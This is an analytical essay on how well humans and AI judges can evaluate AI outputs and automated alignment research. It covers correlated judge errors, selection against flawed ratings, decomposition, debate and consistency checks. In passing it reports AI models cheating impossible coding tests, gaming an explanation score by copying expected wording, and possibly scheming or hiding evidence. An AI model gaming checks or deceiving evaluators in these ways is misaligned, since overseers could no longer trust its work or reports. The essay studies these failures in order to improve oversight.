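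Checking whole transcripts is also slow. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) took 8 to 12 minutes per run, or about 37 hours for the 224 runs they checked. They agreed reasonably well with an AI judge about factual and procedural errors but only slightly about faulty logic or references. The paper concludes that subtle errors need human experts. But low agreement shows only that the AI judge or the reviewers were often wrong, and it could be the reviewers.

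Questions about an agent's motives are even harder. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, point out that a transcript records what an agent did but doesn't by itself show why. A rater can see that an agent deleted a log file without knowing whether it was tidying up or hiding something.

Researchers could measure how well raters identify the cause of an agent's failure by causing failures themselves. They would take a successful run, change one command, let the agent continue, and keep the runs that then failed. Raters would then read each full transcript and try to find the altered step. The researchers could vary the distance between that step and the visible failure to see how quickly accuracy falls as the distance grows.

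## The argument that human judgment fails for more capable systems

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that people will find it harder to catch AI systems' mistakes as the systems improve. They focus on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents, which would study each new system before its release. The research would produce a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals).

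Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, and they still expect serious errors that nobody notices. They give five reasons why reviewers would miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

- Training for human approval leaves the errors that people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that don't resemble human ones.
- Their errors are correlated, because agents share training data and often the same underlying model.
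- They produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.

Later experiments led physicists to abandon the aether, but a mistaken judgment about an AI system could come to light through the release of a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contrasts this with business, where a company can judge work on even a vague task, such as writing a good document about its culture, by the effect on profit.

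### Evidence for the five premises

Experiments give some support to the premises about approval and correlated errors. The other three are mostly forecasts.

Suppose 20% of a model's reports contain a mistake that reviewers notice, and another 10% contain one that they miss. If training for approval removes every mistake that reviewers notice, faulty reports fall from 30% to 10%, but the share of faulty reports that reviewers catch falls from two thirds to zero.

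Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. This fits this premise, but faults in their set-up make it weak evidence about ordinary training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar effect with an automatic score. Changing a model's instructions raised its score for explaining its decisions from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and identified defects no more precisely than before.

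Bowkis and colleagues also cite impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But the testers caught this behaviour, so it isn't an example of an error people miss.

There is good evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve.

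Correlated errors make a panel of AI judges worth much less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated ratings, the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5 independent judges. As more judges are added, the formula's result approaches 1 divided by the correlation. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.49 on two datasets, so the limit there is about two independent judges.

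These studies show that AI errors are correlated, but not that they are more correlated than human errors, because none of the figures compares AI models with people. Human experts can also fall for the same attractive wrong answer, as the economists and machine-learning researchers did when they predicted that AI would speed up programmers.

As an example of a mistake unlike those humans make, Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell what the test is for. The best evidence comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, but Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that rotating or mirroring the board could change its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, though it should have made no difference.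 A beginner who sees the two boards side by side can tell that something is wrong, but even a grandmaster who saw only one of them might not. Researchers could test more directly whether reviewers miss more AI errors than human ones by planting typical errors of both kinds in research reports and comparing how many of each reviewers find.

As the volume of papers grows, reviewers have less time for each one. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten papers but only six minutes on each of 400. The safety researchers in TASTE had six minutes for each proposal, and their unfiltered agreement was close to chance. Reviewers could respond by giving AI research less weight, and the main harm would then be wasted work rather than false confidence. But to decide how much less weight to give it, they need to know roughly how often the research is wrong.

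The premise about arguments beyond human understanding is the most speculative. Software can already check mathematical proofs that few people could follow. But someone still has to decide whether the theorem helps predict how a real AI system will behave.

### Why agreement can reassure wrongly

The statistical core of the argument fits in a small invented example. Each rating is the sum of three parts:

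rating = quality + shared error + individual noise

The shared error, for example from a common liking for long answers, has a variance of 0.25 across outputs. Individual noise has a variance of 1, and ten raters score each output, so the noise in the average score has a variance of 0.10. Reliability is then

(quality variance + 0.25) / (quality variance + 0.25 + 0.10)

| | Mixed systems | Strong systems only |
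|---|---|---|
| Quality variance | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Score variance due to quality | 74% | 22% |
| Score variance due to shared error | 19% | 56% |
| Score variance due to noise | 7% | 22% |

The two columns differ only in the systems being rated; the raters are the same and make errors of the same size. When some systems are good and others bad, the differences in quality are much larger than the error the raters share, so the scores are a good guide to quality. When all the systems are strong, the shared error determines most of the ranking, but the raters still agree fairly well because they all make it.

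A panel whose ratings of weaker systems proved accurate when checked may still rate stronger systems inaccurately, and there may be little indication of this in how often its members agree.

The result depends on the shared error staying the same size. If every strong system writes long, polished answers, a preference for such answers no longer separates them, and the shared error shrinks along with the differences in quality. Finding out whether it shrinks as fast would take outcome data from several generations of systems.

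### Choosing the top-rated output

Developers often generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest rating. This favours outputs that are good, but also outputs that raters overrate. If all the parts in the example follow normal distributions, the winner among the strong outputs will on average exceed a typical output by these amounts:

| Outputs to choose from | Lead in score | Part due to quality | Part due to shared error |
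|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 2.17 | 0.48 | 1.21 |

The rest is noise. Selection still improves quality here, but the winner's score increasingly exaggerates the improvement. A second panel with the same shared error would not reveal this. It would remove the effect of luck in the first ratings, but the winner among 100 would still lead by about 1.31, and 71% of that lead would be shared error.

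Selection can also make quality worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives 60% of the weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the worst output does best. The outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst scores slightly higher than the best. Suppose that the worst output makes up 1% of what a system writes and that the other two are equally common.

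| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Choosing among ten outputs helps because the worst possible output is usually not among them. With 100 outputs, it appears 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears.

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a 2022 experiment described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). They optimised a language model's answers against a reward model and used a separate model to measure quality. The reward model's scores kept rising while measured quality peaked and then fell, whether they selected the highest-scoring of many answers or used reinforcement learning. Because a model measured quality, the experiment shows how optimisation can go wrong but not how soon this would happen with human raters.

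The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score* points out that if raters overrate every output by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and selection does no harm. The harm depends on whether the overrated features become more common as selection gets stronger. Cheap AI labour makes strong selection easier, because a researcher can run an experiment 1,000 ways and report the best result without paying people for 1,000 attempts. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes this mechanism for research papers.

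### Checking can be easier than producing

The main reply is that people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. Leike argued in 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Buyers can compare phones without being able to build one, and football fans can tell which team is ahead. He also cited the NeurIPS conference, where a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions. But most of that agreement was on rejections, and it shows only that the committees were consistent with each other.

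How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested AI models as checkers and found that a Sudoku solution is easy to check even for someone who couldn't have found it. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. This comparison sets a low bar, since a checker that approves every step is right exactly as often as the solver.

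Leike himself names two exceptions. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check, and code that is too dangerous to run may also be harder to check. A reviewer can guard against confusing work by rejecting anything that isn't clearly correct and asking for a simpler version, but this doesn't protect against a wrong argument that looks clear.

More recently, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests that automated research may not need good judgment on hard fuzzy tasks. His reasons are that researchers can now measure progress in many areas, and that models with poor taste could try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repetition removes lucky results, but it won't correct an experiment that measures the wrong thing. If the filter is a flawed rating, the plan also has the selection problem.

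*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports the more modest part of the reply. In the paper, AI agents reduced ten faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper warns that this success may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that the fixes may have damaged abilities nobody tested.

Developers also have a commercial reason to improve evaluation. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that other sciences face the same difficulty, so companies should put a lot of effort into solving it. He adds that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

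### Splitting hard judgments into easier ones

If nobody can judge a whole safety assessment, people might judge its parts instead. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person may only have to judge one disputed step. In other methods, AI assistants answer smaller questions to help a person answer the main one.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. An assessor may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the system awaiting release, and experts may disagree. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

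The parts may have to be much easier to judge than the whole question. If a person judges the whole question correctly 70% of the time, and it splits into ten parts that must all be right, the person needs to judge each part correctly 96.5% of the time to match that, assuming errors on the parts are independent. Debate avoids this by having the person judge only one step, but it relies on the opposing system to find the flaw. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were still often wrong after a debate.

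Combining the answers is a separate problem. Debate breaks a claim into a chain of reasoning, so the conclusion holds if every step holds. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities from studies whose errors may be linked. Suppose ten studies each found no sign of scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing it if it was there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rely on the same false theory of how AI agents behave, which would make them all miss it, the chance is at least one in 20.

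Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't handle links between studies satisfactorily. Some links are easy to find, such as two studies that use the same technique. Others are unknown, and some appear only in groups of three or more studies. The links can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

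One suggestion is to borrow methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then test whether a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would reduce the amount people have to review, but it wouldn't remove a mistake shared by the original studies. If they rely on a false theory, an accurate condensed version will rely on it too.

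### Testing non-experts where experts know the answer

Researchers can already test these methods on tasks that experts can judge but laypeople cannot. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tests, with laypeople standing in for future experts who supervise a system more capable than themselves. They also suggest using research problems whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. The results so far are not encouraging. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned a model did worse than if they had accepted all of its original answers.

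Success in such a test would still be limited evidence. The experts write the answer key, so the test cannot detect an error that they share. In addition, a method that helps a layperson judge a doctor's work might fail when the doctor has to judge something no human understands. Researchers could partly check this by widening the gap between judge and expert in stages, for example by using nurses as judges, then medical students, then laypeople. If the method's benefit shrinks steadily as the gap grows, we should not expect it to last once systems exceed human ability.

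Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, looks for them. The hidden errors provide a reliable answer key, at least for the kinds of error the first team thinks of.

### Checking answers for consistency

Evaluators can find some errors without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, their forecast for Argentina surviving the group stage must be at least 50%. If that forecast is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, though nobody can yet say which.

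Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to chess programs, forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule linking conditional probabilities in 58.8% of cases. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, refused bail but granted it when the defendant's criminal record was made worse. Errors in the chess programs were much rarer, and a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random testing. These language models are old, but the chess results show that the method can find mistakes in a system that already plays better than any human.

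Passing consistency checks is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing them is of error. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes several of the checks, but the forecasts are useless. Physicists who believed in the aether could also have passed, though they were wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang (2026) measured how common consistent errors are by asking models financial questions in varied forms. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variations.

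Consistency can still help to compare systems. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagined a trader betting against a model's forecasts. If the model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can make a guaranteed profit, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency. They then correlated the models' consistency with the accuracy of their forecasts once the results were known. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For a check on "A or B" questions, it was 0.14 and −0.24 on the same two sets.

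Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the strong correlations may partly reflect better models being better at everything. They also corrected a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Like human approval, consistency can therefore stop being a good sign of quality once someone optimises for it.

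*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores answers by how well they help predict other models' answers. Larger models scored higher on average across 85 subject areas, and scores rose with accuracy. However, the method may be least dependable where models' errors are correlated, because a shared misconception could also make their answers predictable.

Consistency checks are also harder to apply to fuzzy tasks, because they need a rule that connects the answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) restricts its method to factual questions with a fixed set of answers. For research proposals, evaluators could check that a judge's preferences aren't circular and don't change when someone pads a proposal with repetition, but both checks would miss a judge's bias if the judge always preferred the more fashionable topic.
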